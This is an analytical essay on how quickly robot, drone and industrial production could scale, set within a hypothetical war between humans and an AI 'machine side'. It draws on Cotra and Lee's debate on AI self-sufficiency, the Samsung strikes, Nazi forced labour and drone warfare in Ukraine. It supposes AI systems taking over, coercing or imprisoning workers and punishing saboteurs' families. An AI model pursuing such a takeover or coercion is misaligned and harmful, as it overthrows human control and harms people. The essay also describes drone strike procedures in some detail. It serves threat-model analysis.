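Forecasters have repeatedly guessed too low. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (July 2024) predicted 38,000 humanoids a year by 2030. Manufacturers passed that number in the first nine months of 2026, by Counterpoint's count. Omdia has since raised its forecast to more than a million a year by the early 2030s.

Several forecasts for 2030 are now close together. Smart Analytics Global expects about 500,000 humanoids a year, and IDC expects over 510,000. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 from China alone, not counting robots that makers keep for their own use. These forecasts imply that growth will slow considerably. Smart Analytics Global expects 60,000 shipments in 2026, so reaching 500,000 four years later would mean doubling about every 16 months. Counterpoint's forecast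 of just over 50,000 for 2026 already looks low, because manufacturers would reach it even if they shipped fewer robots in the fourth quarter than in the third.

The longest forecast comes from the research firm Berg Insight, which expects robot shipments to grow from 16,000 in 2026 to 26 million in 2040, according to I-Connect007. The industry has already passed the starting figure, though Berg may count only full-size robots. The 16,000 figure is probably for 2025, because at Berg's growth rate of 63.7% a year, shipments would take 15 years rather than 14 to reach 26 million.

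Shipment forecasts don't show what the robots will be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI scientists, economists and skilled forecasters every month, asked its panel about a "coffee test", in which a robot has to make a cup of coffee without error in three unfamiliar places as complicated as an ordinary home. According to Imnovation's *The Dawn of Intelligent Robotics and the Shift in How We Work*, the panel expected robots to pass reliably from 2034 onwards and to remove an appendix without human help by 2040. If the panel and the market forecasters are both right, companies will be selling half a million humanoids a year for several years before robots can reliably pass the coffee test.

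### What robot hands can do

Robots move around much better than they handle objects. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a task-by-task review of the evidence for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that robots were delivering food and carrying goods commercially, but most robotic work that involved assembling or handling objects was still in the laboratory.

Robots did best at simple tasks in places that engineers had arranged around them. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. By contrast, a robot from the company Physical Intelligence could unlock a door with a key, but it took about five times as long as a person and had probably practised on that lock. No robot could assemble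 flat-pack furniture. In the closest attempt, the robot held the planks in place while a person put in the screws.

Rivière and Denain found that robots typically took three to ten times as long as people to do a task. Long shifts make up for some of that, since a robot working at a third of human speed for 20 hours a day does nearly as much as a person in an eight-hour shift. Rivière and Denain considered it a bigger problem that few developers had shown a robot using its skill on new objects or in new places.

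The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, thinks today's humanoid robots will not learn dexterity through their makers' current methods. He argued in a 2025 essay that people rely heavily on touch when they handle objects, but companies that train robots on videos of people working capture almost no touch data. A video shows a hand turning a bolt, but not the resistance a mechanic feels when the thread has crossed. If Brooks is right, the machine side would need better sensors and a great deal of new data from physical work, and could not solve the problem by running more copies of its AI.

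Binder replies, in effect, that good control can make up for poor hands. His examples are amputees, who have farmed and welded with split hooks (two rigid fingers on a cable, with no sense of touch), and factories, which could fix tools directly to robot arms so that no hand has to grip them. The amputee example is weaker, because an amputee has spent a lifetime handling objects and can feel a load through the rest of the arm. Redesigning the work to suit robots would help a great deal in a new drone factory, where engineers could choose parts that simple grippers can join. It would help less with repairs to old or damaged equipment, which is one reason the machine side might still need people.

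### How long robots would take to double

Once robots can do all the work of making more robots, each generation can build the next. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe this process in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note. They estimate in two ways how long the number of robots would take to double at first.

One method compares the value of factories and machines with the value of what they make in a year. If a factory worth $1 billion produces $500 million of new equipment a year, it takes two years to produce its own value. The note puts American manufacturing in 2022 at $2.6 billion of output from $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both figures must be in trillions, since a single large factory can cost billions, but the mistake does not affect the ratio:

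5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

This simple division ignores compounding. If new machines went to work immediately, the stock would double in about a year and a half. But the division also ignores wear and the mines, power stations and railways that supply manufacturers. Davidson and Hadshar also leave out the cost of labour, but think that running factories day and night would outweigh it. They then allow for AI making the same equipment two to four times as productive, and arrive at a doubling time of a year or less.

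That last step assumes that "superhumanly smart and motivated AIs" run the factories. Human-level AI could improve badly run factories, but it would have no such advantage over good managers. Without the extra productivity, the first method gives an estimate of roughly two years.

The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back the cost of making it. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that a robot would do six times as much work, because it would work three times as many hours and match the most productive workers, who do about twice as much as the average. It would produce $240,000 of work a year, so if it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to one or two years because new factories take time and money to build, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the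 engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

The result depends heavily on robots being cheap and working as well as people. In the World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'* (2026), Daniela Rus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said she could supply a robot that washed dishes or folded clothes, but that "it might cost you half a million dollars". At that price, the payback time rises from five months to about two years, before counting the cost of new factories. If the robot also worked at a third of human speed, payback would take more than six years. Mass production should lower the price, but the first robots would have to come from factories that had not yet achieved those savings.

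Davidson and Hadshar expect an earlier period in which AI directs human workers, and they think this could raise physical output about tenfold. They assume that each worker's output doubles, that better-run firms triple it again, and that the number of manual workers doubles as office workers lose their jobs. The estimate seems optimistic, since the extra workers would also need machines and materials. It also depends on people following the AI's instructions, which they might refuse to do during an uprising.

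They expect later growth to be much faster, doubling in weeks or even days, but by then the robots would be using nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), which is outside a scenario limited to present technology.

### How fast a whole economy could grow

Binder's estimate covers the suppliers that Davidson and Hadshar's ratio leaves out. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which list what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the buildings and equipment each industry owns. From these he calculates how fast the whole system could expand if robots did all the work and every industry grew at the same rate.

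Suppose a single industry owns machinery worth 100 and produces 80 a year after paying for materials. It needs 10 of the 80 to replace worn-out machines. If the other 70 goes into new machines, the stock grows by 70% a year and doubles in about 16 months. If people instead consume four-fifths of the 80, only 6 is left for new machines after replacements, and doubling takes about 12 years. With 402 industries, the calculation also has to find a mix of products that leaves no industry short of supplies.

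Binder says people consume roughly four-fifths of output today. There is little point in building more factories at present, because there would be nobody to work in them. Robots would remove that limit. He finds that a fully automated economy using American methods from 2017 could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the doubling time, because they are a small part of total output. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would bring it closer to two years.

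These figures assume an economy that is already automated. Binder also considers what would happen if AI able to do human work arrived today, when there are few robots and few machine tools to make them. In a simpler model with 71 sectors, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions a year within a few years, largely because companies switch existing factories and materials to making robots.

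The method has worked well in peacetime. In 1945 its inventor, the economist Wassily Leontief, used it to predict how much steel America would need in 1950, and he was within a couple of percentage points. A war would break some of its assumptions. Binder's model assumes that the automated economy has every industry it needs, but in a war the machine side might hold drone factories without the chip plants or mines that supply them. Each missing supplier could limit the production of everything that depended on it.

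Binder argues that if robots could do all but one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. That works if those people can learn the job and are willing to do it, but in a war they might be on the side the machines were fighting.

### Factories and gearboxes

The most detailed test of these growth rates, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), looks at parts and buildings. It assumes that robots suddenly become useful for most manual work, so that demand is almost unlimited, and that ordinary engineers and workers still run the factories. It leaves out robots building other robots.

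One analysis found that most parts would not limit robot production. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, far more than millions of robots would need. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A basic humanoid needs six of one type, the planetary reducer, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year. That is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other customers received any. More complex hands could triple the number of reducers per robot.

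Denain and Rivière think suppliers could increase reducer production ten- to thirtyfold by 2030 if demand is strong. Robot makers would also need assembly plants. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an American car plant can take as little as six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with perhaps 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

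They estimated what the world could be making by the end of 2030 if the surge in demand began at the end of 2027:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Clearly achievable per year by end of 2030 | More ambitious but plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

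The more ambitious figure for humanoids is ten to twenty times the market forecasts for 2030, but only about a hundredth of Shulman's billion. It fits Binder's slow start fairly well, since much of the first year would go into building factories rather than robots.

Even if robot production doubles quickly, it can take years to become large when the starting number is small. If humanoid production began at 50,000 a year and doubled every year, it would take more than seven years to reach 10 million a year. With a doubling time of two years, it would take about 15. To get there sooner, the machine side would have to take over existing car and electronics factories instead of waiting for robots to multiply.

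American fighter production grew by 25% a year before the country's wartime mobilisation and 180% a year during it, according to Denain and Rivière. At the wartime rate, production doubled about every eight months, faster than Binder's automated economy would, because the country moved existing workers and factories into making weapons instead of building a whole economy from scratch. Humans and AI could each convert the factories they held in the same way. But building a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing took America four years, even with government money and wartime urgency.

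### Why humanoid counts say little about military power

The number of humanoid robots is a poor measure of the size of a machine force. A humanoid that can perform at a trade fair may be useless on rough ground under fire. In 2025 the world made about a thousand drones for every humanoid. Many of those drones were civilian, but drones can carry cameras or bombs without legs or hands. Small workshops can assemble them without waiting for a large factory, as they have during the war in Ukraine.

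Factory robots can add more to military strength than robots that fight. A welding arm, for example, can help build the lorries that supply forces in the field. Humanoid robots would matter most if they could do the jobs in mines, power stations and repair shops that still require people. Binder expects a country with fully automated industry to need no workers in its arms factories and fewer and fewer soldiers, so a small population could field far more firepower than a much larger one that still relied on human labour.

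He calculates that if output doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. If doubling took two years, the same head start would mean twice the production, and if it took four years, about 1.4 times. The advantage would also shrink if the human side captured or destroyed some of the factories.

The machine side would have to choose between weapons now and more factories later. Binder estimates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months instead of every year. He assumes the other half goes to goods for people, but drones and ammunition would use up output in the same way. An early human attack could therefore slow the machines' growth, even if it destroyed very little, by forcing them to put more output into defence.

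Very little of this growth would come in time to affect a six-month war. Both sides would fight mainly with the weapons they already had and whatever existing factories could make. If humans began with more usable weapons, they would have good reason to try to win quickly, because each further year would favour the machines as long as their industry grew faster than people could damage it.

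## How long the machines would need human workers

The fastest estimates of growth assume that robots do all the work of making more robots. Until they can, people must do some of that work, and a general strike could shut down the machine side's factories without anyone having to fight past the drones that guard them. The outcome of the war may therefore depend on how long the factories need human workers.

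### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed a test of AI self-sufficiency in Planned Obsolescence, which is whether AI could go on copying itself if every human died. The test covers the AI systems and the chips, industry and robots that sustain them. She thought an AI population that could pass it might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

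The AI systems would have to use robots to constantly maintain their power supply and data centers just to stay switched on. To expand, they would also have to run the whole chip supply chain, starting with the quartz mines.

Whether AI could manage without human workers depends on which jobs people have let it do, as well as on what it is able to do. Cotra imagines a world where AI could run power stations through robots, but people still do that job. If everyone died, the AI might struggle to build the robots it needed before the grid failed. A government could therefore preserve some leverage by keeping people in its power stations after AI became able to replace them. Cotra doubts that this leverage would last long. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate within a couple of years of being able to, because they could then produce things faster and more cheaply.

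### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra set out a scale that applies to one sector of the economy at a time. A sector reaches adequacy once machines can produce something in it without people, however slowly. Farming has not reached it, since its machines still need people. AI research may be close. Cotra thinks progress would stop within weeks if AI agents replaced every human researcher, but she would not be very surprised if the agents could already make some progress alone.

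A sector reaches parity when removing the AI would slow it more than removing all the people. Cotra expects AI research to reach parity a couple of years after adequacy. The field would then have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands, though people would still be better at many parts of the work. A sector reaches supremacy when its output would rise if people left, as has happened in chess. A person teamed with a chess program can still draw against another program, but only by accepting every move their own program suggests.

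A sector can pass parity and still be very vulnerable to a strike. Suppose a drone factory would lose 90% of its output without AI and 80% without people. It has passed parity, but a walkout would still stop most of its production. Strikes could therefore remain powerful well into the mixed stage, which begins at adequacy.

### Whether supremacy would make a takeover trivial

Cotra also applies the scale to AI production, meaning all the chip factories, equipment makers, power plants and other industry needed to make and run AI. She writes that once AI reached supremacy in this production, every country would be "wholly reliant on its entirely-automated military", and AI systems could trivially take over the world if they wanted to.

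She reasons that producing AI takes an extremely wide range of physical and scientific skills. AI that surpassed people at all these skills would also surpass them at any physical task whose result an outsider could check, such as mining ore or blowing something up, so human soldiers would only get in its way.

But governments might not use everything that AI could do. *What will be left for us to work on?* divides the spread of AI into four steps: new capabilities, products that use them, early adoption, and changes to whole organisations. Chip factories could complete all four while armies were still on the third. A government might also keep human crews as insurance against a revolt, even if they made its forces weaker. Shulman's argument about rivalry suggests that many governments would give up this insurance, but that is a political prediction that does not follow from AI's supremacy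 in production.

If every military were fully automated and all the AI systems acted together, a takeover would indeed be trivial, because nobody else would be armed. It would be much harder if some systems stayed loyal to their governments. Cotra also expects AI to reach supremacy in research before it does in production, so the AI in her claim would be well above human level.

### Ten years or fifty

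Cotra debated these forecasts with Timothy B. Lee in Asterisk in 2026. She again gave better-than-even odds of self-sufficient AI within ten years. Lee put the chance at under 10% within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

Cotra and Lee's disagreement is partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly poor control, which better AI would fix. Lee thinks robots' bodies are also far from dexterous or durable enough. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Lee expects that even after someone builds a robot with all the abilities of a person, it would take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair.

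Lee expects factory automation to follow the same path as Waymo, the self-driving taxi company. Ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. In a factory, a robot bolted to the floor does nearly all of a job, and a person brings it parts or repairs it. Because that arrangement is cheaper than a humanoid robot, companies may have little reason to automate the last 1% of the work.

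In a war, the machine side could ignore some of these costs, but its robots would still need repair. Suppose each robot runs for seven days before it breaks down, and fixing it takes another robot two days, including making the spare part. That leaves five days of other work for every seven days a robot runs. If each repair took seven days, the robots could do nothing but repair each other, however many there were. If they ran for a year between breakdowns, the same seven-day repair would take up only about 2% of their work.

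Cotra said she would lengthen her forecast if general-purpose robotics made no progress in the next couple of years. Lee said he would shorten his if the number of cheap, reliable humanoids rose quickly, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines to suit the robots. Humanoid shipments have risen quickly, but Denain and Rivière note that few of the robots can do much useful work, so the increase is only weak evidence so far that Lee's forecast is too long.

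### What chip workers know

Lee also doubts that AI would have all the knowledge it needed. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Much of what the workers know is tacit knowledge, or skill that nobody has written down. For example, thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

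Cotra replied that companies could train AI on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable, or that AI could learn well enough to work out unfamiliar tasks from textbooks and experiments. Lee questioned whether automation would be profitable, since replacing the workers might save their salaries without making the factory any faster. Cotra answered that AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, so there is great pressure to build new factories. Lee agreed that new factories would be profitable, but thought the hard part might be passing on the experts' knowledge.

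Arvind Narayanan told Cotra in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that he expects AI to learn to deal with unusual cases, but mostly by doing real tasks inside real organisations. If so, the machine side could learn the work of a chip factory only after people had let AI into it, which they are already doing. Saleem reports in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union’s Leverage* that Samsung and as many as 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers, share live data from its chip lines, and that Samsung also feeds this data into AI meant to run the factories.

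Lee's thought experiment is harsher than a war would be, because the machine side would still have some of the experts, willing or not. It could also fight for a while with the chips it already had. A lack of tacit knowledge would therefore limit it more in a war of several years than in one of six months.

### Thousands of workers or tens of millions

Before AI became self-sufficient, it might need only a small number of people. Cotra asked Lee about a population of AI systems sustained by a thousand unskilled workers, whom the AI would direct through cameras and earpieces. Lee thought this would be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, if people put up with it, but that it would take tens of millions of workers. Cotra was picturing millions of robots, with people doing only odd jobs.

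Lee's reason is that the remaining jobs are scattered across the world. People cut timber, climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. If the AI needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the robots can't. He was not sure how many workers this would take, but said it might be millions or even hundreds of millions.

His estimate is probably too high for a short war, because he counted the workers behind a whole modern civilisation and the machine side could do without many of its products during the war. It would not need the Chilean mine, for example, until its stocks of the mineral ran out. But it would also need workers to make weapons.

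Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to count them and track how the number falls, because once it reached the thousands, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to keep the AIs running. If the machine side needed one armed robot to guard every 20 workers, it would need 250 robots for 5,000 workers and a million for 20 million. A small workforce could organise a strike more easily, but the machine side could also pay or imprison every worker.

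### What strikes can stop

A dispute over bonuses at Samsung Electronics in 2026 gives some idea of how a strike can affect highly automated factories. Samsung is one of three companies that make high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, according to Fortune (2026). One night in April, many of its workers skipped a shift after a protest. Profit's *Samsung's chip output drops 18% overnight as workers protest over pay* (2026) reports the union's figures for the drop in output. The union said that output fell by 18% for memory chips and by 58% at the foundry, which makes chips for other companies. Samsung declined to comment. A single night is too short to show how long the factories could have kept running without the workers.

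The union then planned an 18-day walkout. According to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung starts winding down chip production six days before planned 18-day strike*, Samsung began cutting production before the walkout, and more than 43,000 people, over half of the chip division's workforce, signed up to take part. An analyst estimated that the lines would need another two to three weeks to recover, so the walkout could have disrupted production for about twice its own length. But the research firm TrendForce expected it to affect only 3 to 4% of the world's supply of DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Strikers would have to stop production at many companies at once to seriously harm an AI that controlled most of the industry.

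The long walkout never happened. On 18 May, a court ordered that Samsung's safety systems and wafer processes keep running during any strike (SemiMedia, *South Korean court limits Samsung Electronics union strike over chip operations*, 2026). One lawyer told Financial News (2026) that the ruling effectively banned the strike. Samsung then agreed to a deal making about 78,000 employees eligible for bonuses of roughly $370,000 each (Sobhan, *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*, 2026). Nearly 74% of the union's members voted for it, but a smaller union of consumer electronics workers went to court to block it. The largest union then lost so many members that it reportedly no longer represented a majority of the workforce (Fan, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*, 2026).

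The machine side could also use pay to divide strikers, and in a war it could offer food, medicine or safety for their families. People striking to regain their government would be harder to buy off than Samsung's workers, who wanted money. But the machine side would only have to win over enough strikers to keep its most important factories running.

Companies may also remove this leverage by automating before any war begins. Samsung (2026) plans to turn all its factories into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030. It had commercial reasons to do so regardless of the union, and it announced the plan in March, before the April walkout, although Saleem's article presents the automation as a way to weaken the union.

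### Forced labour and sabotage

If pay didn't attract enough workers, the machine side could force people to work. Nazi Germany ran much of its war industry on forced labour. The International Labour Office cited an estimate of 8.6 million foreign workers and prisoners of war in Germany by January 1944. Official figures for late summer 1944 give 7.6 million, about a quarter of all registered workers. A few hundred thousand had come voluntarily, but the authorities had conscripted or deported most of the others. In 1944, foreigners made one in four of the German army's tanks, lorries and shells, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Forced Laborers in Wartime Germany*.

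Germany was not unique. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) compared German, Japanese and Soviet rule over conquered territory with the Allied occupation of Germany's Ruhr region in the 1920s. He concluded that ruthless invaders can make industrial societies work for them by repressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate. City dwellers may be especially easy to coerce, because an occupier can cut off the wages, electricity and food they depend on.

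The comparison is imperfect because Germany had millions of its own citizens to supervise the foreign workers and do the most skilled work. The machine side would have to rely on AI supervisors and whatever human collaborators it could find. Unlike a human foreman, AI could watch every worker at once, but it would still need machines or people to enforce its orders.

Forced workers can also commit sabotage while appearing to cooperate. In the mixed stage, sabotage could hurt the machine side more than a strike, because it could also stop machines that can run without people. A supervisor that does not fully understand a job will find it hard to tell sabotage from an honest mistake, so workers with tacit knowledge would be the hardest to replace and to police. As AI learned their jobs, it would need them less and catch sabotage more easily.

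Saboteurs would risk their lives, and the machine side could also punish their families or workmates. Sabotage might also wreck power stations and factories that people would need after the war. Nazi Germany's forced labourers had good reason to want Germany to lose, but its factories kept producing weapons until Allied armies and bombers overwhelmed them. If the machine side were willing to coerce workers as Germany did, strikes and sabotage would probably succeed only in support of an armed attack.

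## What the war in Ukraine shows about automated forces

An armed attack on the machine side would have to get past its drones and ground robots. The best evidence of how such machines fight comes from the war in Ukraine. Russia invaded in February 2022, and the two armies were still fighting at the end of 2026. Both use huge numbers of drones, and Ukraine's ground robots carry out about a thousand missions a day. People steer most of these machines, so the war shows more about cheap uncrewed weapons than about AI.

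Most of the detailed figures come from Ukraine's government and armed forces. Each side has reason to exaggerate its own output and the other's losses, and outsiders can check few of the numbers.

### Output, cost and casualties

The most widely used attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that carries explosives and whose pilot wears goggles showing its camera feed. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews, reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year.

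Ukraine's drone output rose again in 2026, but claims about how much differ. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July that Ukraine made 10 million drones of all kinds a year and aimed for 20 million, as Struck-Feshchenko reported in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, said that Ukraine planned to make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026 and even more drones of other types, which would put the total well above Zelensky's 10 million, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

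Purchases give a better idea of the growth. Ukraine's defence ministry said in October that drone deliveries to its purchasing agency had risen almost 3.7 times compared with the same period of 2025 (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, 2026). The agency's contracts for FPV drones already exceeded the total for all of 2025 by 54%, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026). At that pace, its FPV orders for the full year would be roughly double those of 2025.

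That is about as fast as Binder expects a fully automated economy to grow, and Ukraine did it with human workers while under bombardment. The growth was so fast partly because Ukraine was assembling simple products from imported parts. Molloy says drone makers still depend almost entirely on China for magnets, motors, microelectronics and processors.

The available figures for Russia cover drone launches rather than production. Sandboxx's *In 2025 Russia launched five times more drones against Ukraine* (2026) reports that Russia launched about 55,000 one-way attack drones in 2025. That count covers larger aircraft that fly into their targets and excludes Russia's FPV drones. The Wall Street Journal's *Ukraine's New Air-Power Paradigm* reports that Ukraine now has more short-range drones at the front than Russia does.

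The cheapest drones cost less than many phones. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) gives these approximate prices:

| Equipment | Use | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled FPV drone | Attacks near the front | From $350 |
| Sting (Ukraine) | Shooting down other drones | $2,300 |
| Hornet (American-made, used by Ukraine) | Attacks up to 200 km away | $5,000 |
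| Shahed type (Russia) | Long-range attacks | From $35,000 |
| Lancet X-51 (Russia) | Similar range and warhead to the Hornet | $68,000 |

Drones caused less than 10% of casualties in 2022 and up to 80% in 2025, according to a French Institute of International Relations report cited in The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). Molloy also gives about 80%, but says elsewhere in the same study that artillery still causes most casualties. These claims may conflict partly because some attacks use both, with drones finding targets for the guns and helping gunners correct their aim. The 80% figure is safest as an upper estimate.

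By a rough estimate, Ukraine used about seven drones per Russian casualty in 2025, which would cost about $2,500 at the lowest FPV price. Molloy reports that Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month that year, or about 2.4 million in total, and Euromaidan Press puts Russian losses at 418,000 killed and wounded. The estimate assumes that drones caused 80% of those losses. It leaves out the cost of the crews, and many of the drones attacked vehicles or buildings instead of people. Even if the true cost per casualty were ten times higher, it would be small compared with the cost of training and equipping a soldier.

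### How a drone strike works

The details vary between units, but an FPV attack usually involves several people and at least two drones:

1. A reconnaissance crew flies a camera drone over the front and looks for movement. Software called Delta combines its video with other reports on a shared map.
2. A commander chooses a target and assigns a strike crew.
3. The crew prepares an FPV drone and launches it from a hidden position. They keep the antenna away from the pilot, because the enemy can trace its signal and attack the place it comes from.
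4. The pilot flies the drone towards the target by watching its video. If it uses a modern digital radio, software keeps changing the frequency to make the signal harder to jam or intercept.
5. In the last seconds, some drones can steer themselves into the target even if jamming has cut the link to the pilot.
6. The reconnaissance crew checks the damage and calls for another attack if the first one failed.

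Software now does much of the combining of information, protecting of the radio link and steering of drones at the end of their flight. People still decide what to attack and do most of the flying. One of Molloy's interviewees said that there were "pretty substantial legal barriers" to letting drones choose their own targets, so people may still do some of this work more because of law and caution than because of the software's limits. An AI fighting humans would have no reason to respect those barriers.

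### Remote control and autonomy

A person steers a remote-controlled machine over a radio link, a cable or the internet. In an autonomous machine, software controls how it moves, and perhaps what it attacks. Many weapons combine the two. The Hornet can attack targets semi-autonomously, for example, and some interceptor drones launch automatically or partly automatically when radar detects an incoming aircraft.

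Drone pilots no longer have to be near the fighting. In March 2026, Ukrainian operators made the first confirmed interception of Shahed drones by remotely operated interceptors, and the defence minister said in April that operators would be able to work from hundreds or even thousands of kilometres away. The interceptors still needed trained pilots and radar crews. A Ukrainian operator told Molloy that manufacturers were all working on fully autonomous interceptors but were "not there yet".

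Drone pilots are scarce, and both armies try to kill them. Russia planned to recruit large numbers of students for its drone force, but reached only 16% of its target in four months, according to a Ukrainian drone operator who spoke to the Kyiv Independent. By August 2025, Ukraine had begun killing the pilots of Rubikon, Russia's best drone unit. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research organisation, thinks these losses had greatly weakened the unit by early 2026. In *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026), ISW adds that rapid expansion was probably lowering the quality of Rubikon's recruits and training.

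The machine side would not have this problem, because it could copy its best pilot. In this war, that advantage would probably matter more than better planning.

But AI pilots in a data centre would need a connection to every drone, which the enemy could jam or cut. A $350 drone probably couldn't carry computers big enough to run human-level AI. It could instead carry a simpler program that recognised vehicles or people and flew at them, while the AI planned the attack from far away. Such a program might be easier to fool than a pilot watching the video.

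### Measures and countermeasures

In 2023, most FPV drones used two radio bands, and jammers could concentrate on those. Over the next two years, drone makers spread the drones' signals over a range from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. Armies then needed many more jammers to cover the range, and Molloy says the jammers still leave gaps along the front.

Drones can avoid jamming by using fibre-optic cable. The drone unwinds the cable behind it, and the video and steering commands pass through the cable instead of by radio. A Ukrainian radio specialist documented such Russian drones in March 2024, and Ukrainian forces had their own a week later. By January 2026, the drones typically flew 15 to 25 kilometres, and some have since reportedly reached 40 to 50. They can also fly into cellars and tunnels, where a radio-controlled drone would lose its signal.

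Copying was harder than the one-week response suggests. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. The drones became common only after producers made cable much more cheaply. The price has since risen from about $300 to $2,500 for a 50-kilometre spool, which has hurt Russia more because it relies more on these drones. Both armies buy most of their cable from China, often from the same suppliers.

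The spool of cable makes a drone heavier and less agile, and the cable catches on trees, so pilots have to fly slowly through woods. Ukrainian soldiers in Russia's Kursk region shot down many of these slow drones with shotguns.

Russia also began extending its drones' range by fitting large numbers of them with terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, as ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes. The attacks grew heavier in January 2026, but SpaceX then blocked Russian users. A private company had cut one of an army's best communication links without using force, and Rob Lee, an expert on the Russian military, told Kyiv Independent that Russia had no comparable system. Control of satellite networks could matter just as much in a war over AI, and the machine side might already have it.

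Ukraine has also made interceptors, which are drones that ram other drones or attack them with nets or guns. A Ukrainian crew first used an FPV drone to destroy a fixed-wing drone in February 2024, and Ukraine made 100,000 interceptors in 2025. Its drone force said it intercepted 2,975 Russian drones in January 2026 and 7,674 in March, according to ISW's *러시아 공세 작전 평가, 2026년 4월 9일* (2026).

These defences work well against large attacks. On 13 and 14 May, Russia launched 1,567 attack drones, and Ukraine's air force claimed to have shot down or jammed 1,473 of them, or 94%. Interceptors accounted for around 30% of those. A Sting interceptor costs less than a tenth as much as a Shahed attack drone, so the defender can afford to miss several times.

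No weapon in this war has kept its advantage for long without changes. AI could design the next change faster than a human team, but someone would still have to make the new part, test it and deliver it to the front. The human side could also copy captured machines. People would find it much harder to keep up if the machine side controlled the factories that made parts for both sides.

### What ground robots do

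Ukraine's ground robots carried out 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to defence ministry figures in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Channel 24's *Украинские военные установили рекорд по применению НРК* (2026) shows that the number rose every month in between. Units earn points for each confirmed mission and spend them on equipment, so they have good reason to record every mission.

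Most of these missions are supply runs. Drones have made the last few kilometres to the front too dangerous for ordinary lorries and ambulances, and some soldiers stay in the same position for 90 to 120 days. Robots bring them food, water and ammunition, and carry away the wounded. Molloy says that ground robots still struggle to manoeuvre in mud, cities and other complex terrain, and are better suited to supply and evacuation than to combat.

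Nobody has published a reliable loss rate for ground robots. Ukraine claimed in November to have hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022, as Vivdych reported in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (2026). The larger number may include robots that Russia could repair. Neither count shows how long a robot lasts, because we don't know how many Russia used.

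Ukraine has attacked a few positions without sending infantry. In May 2026, its 100th Brigade carried out a successful local assault with three robots. One distracted the defenders while another brought 300 kilograms of explosives to their shelter, according to Channel 24's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*. In September, Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps described robots that fired grenade launchers at Russian positions and then blew themselves up inside the fortifications. The corps had used large drones to carry some of the robots behind Russian lines.

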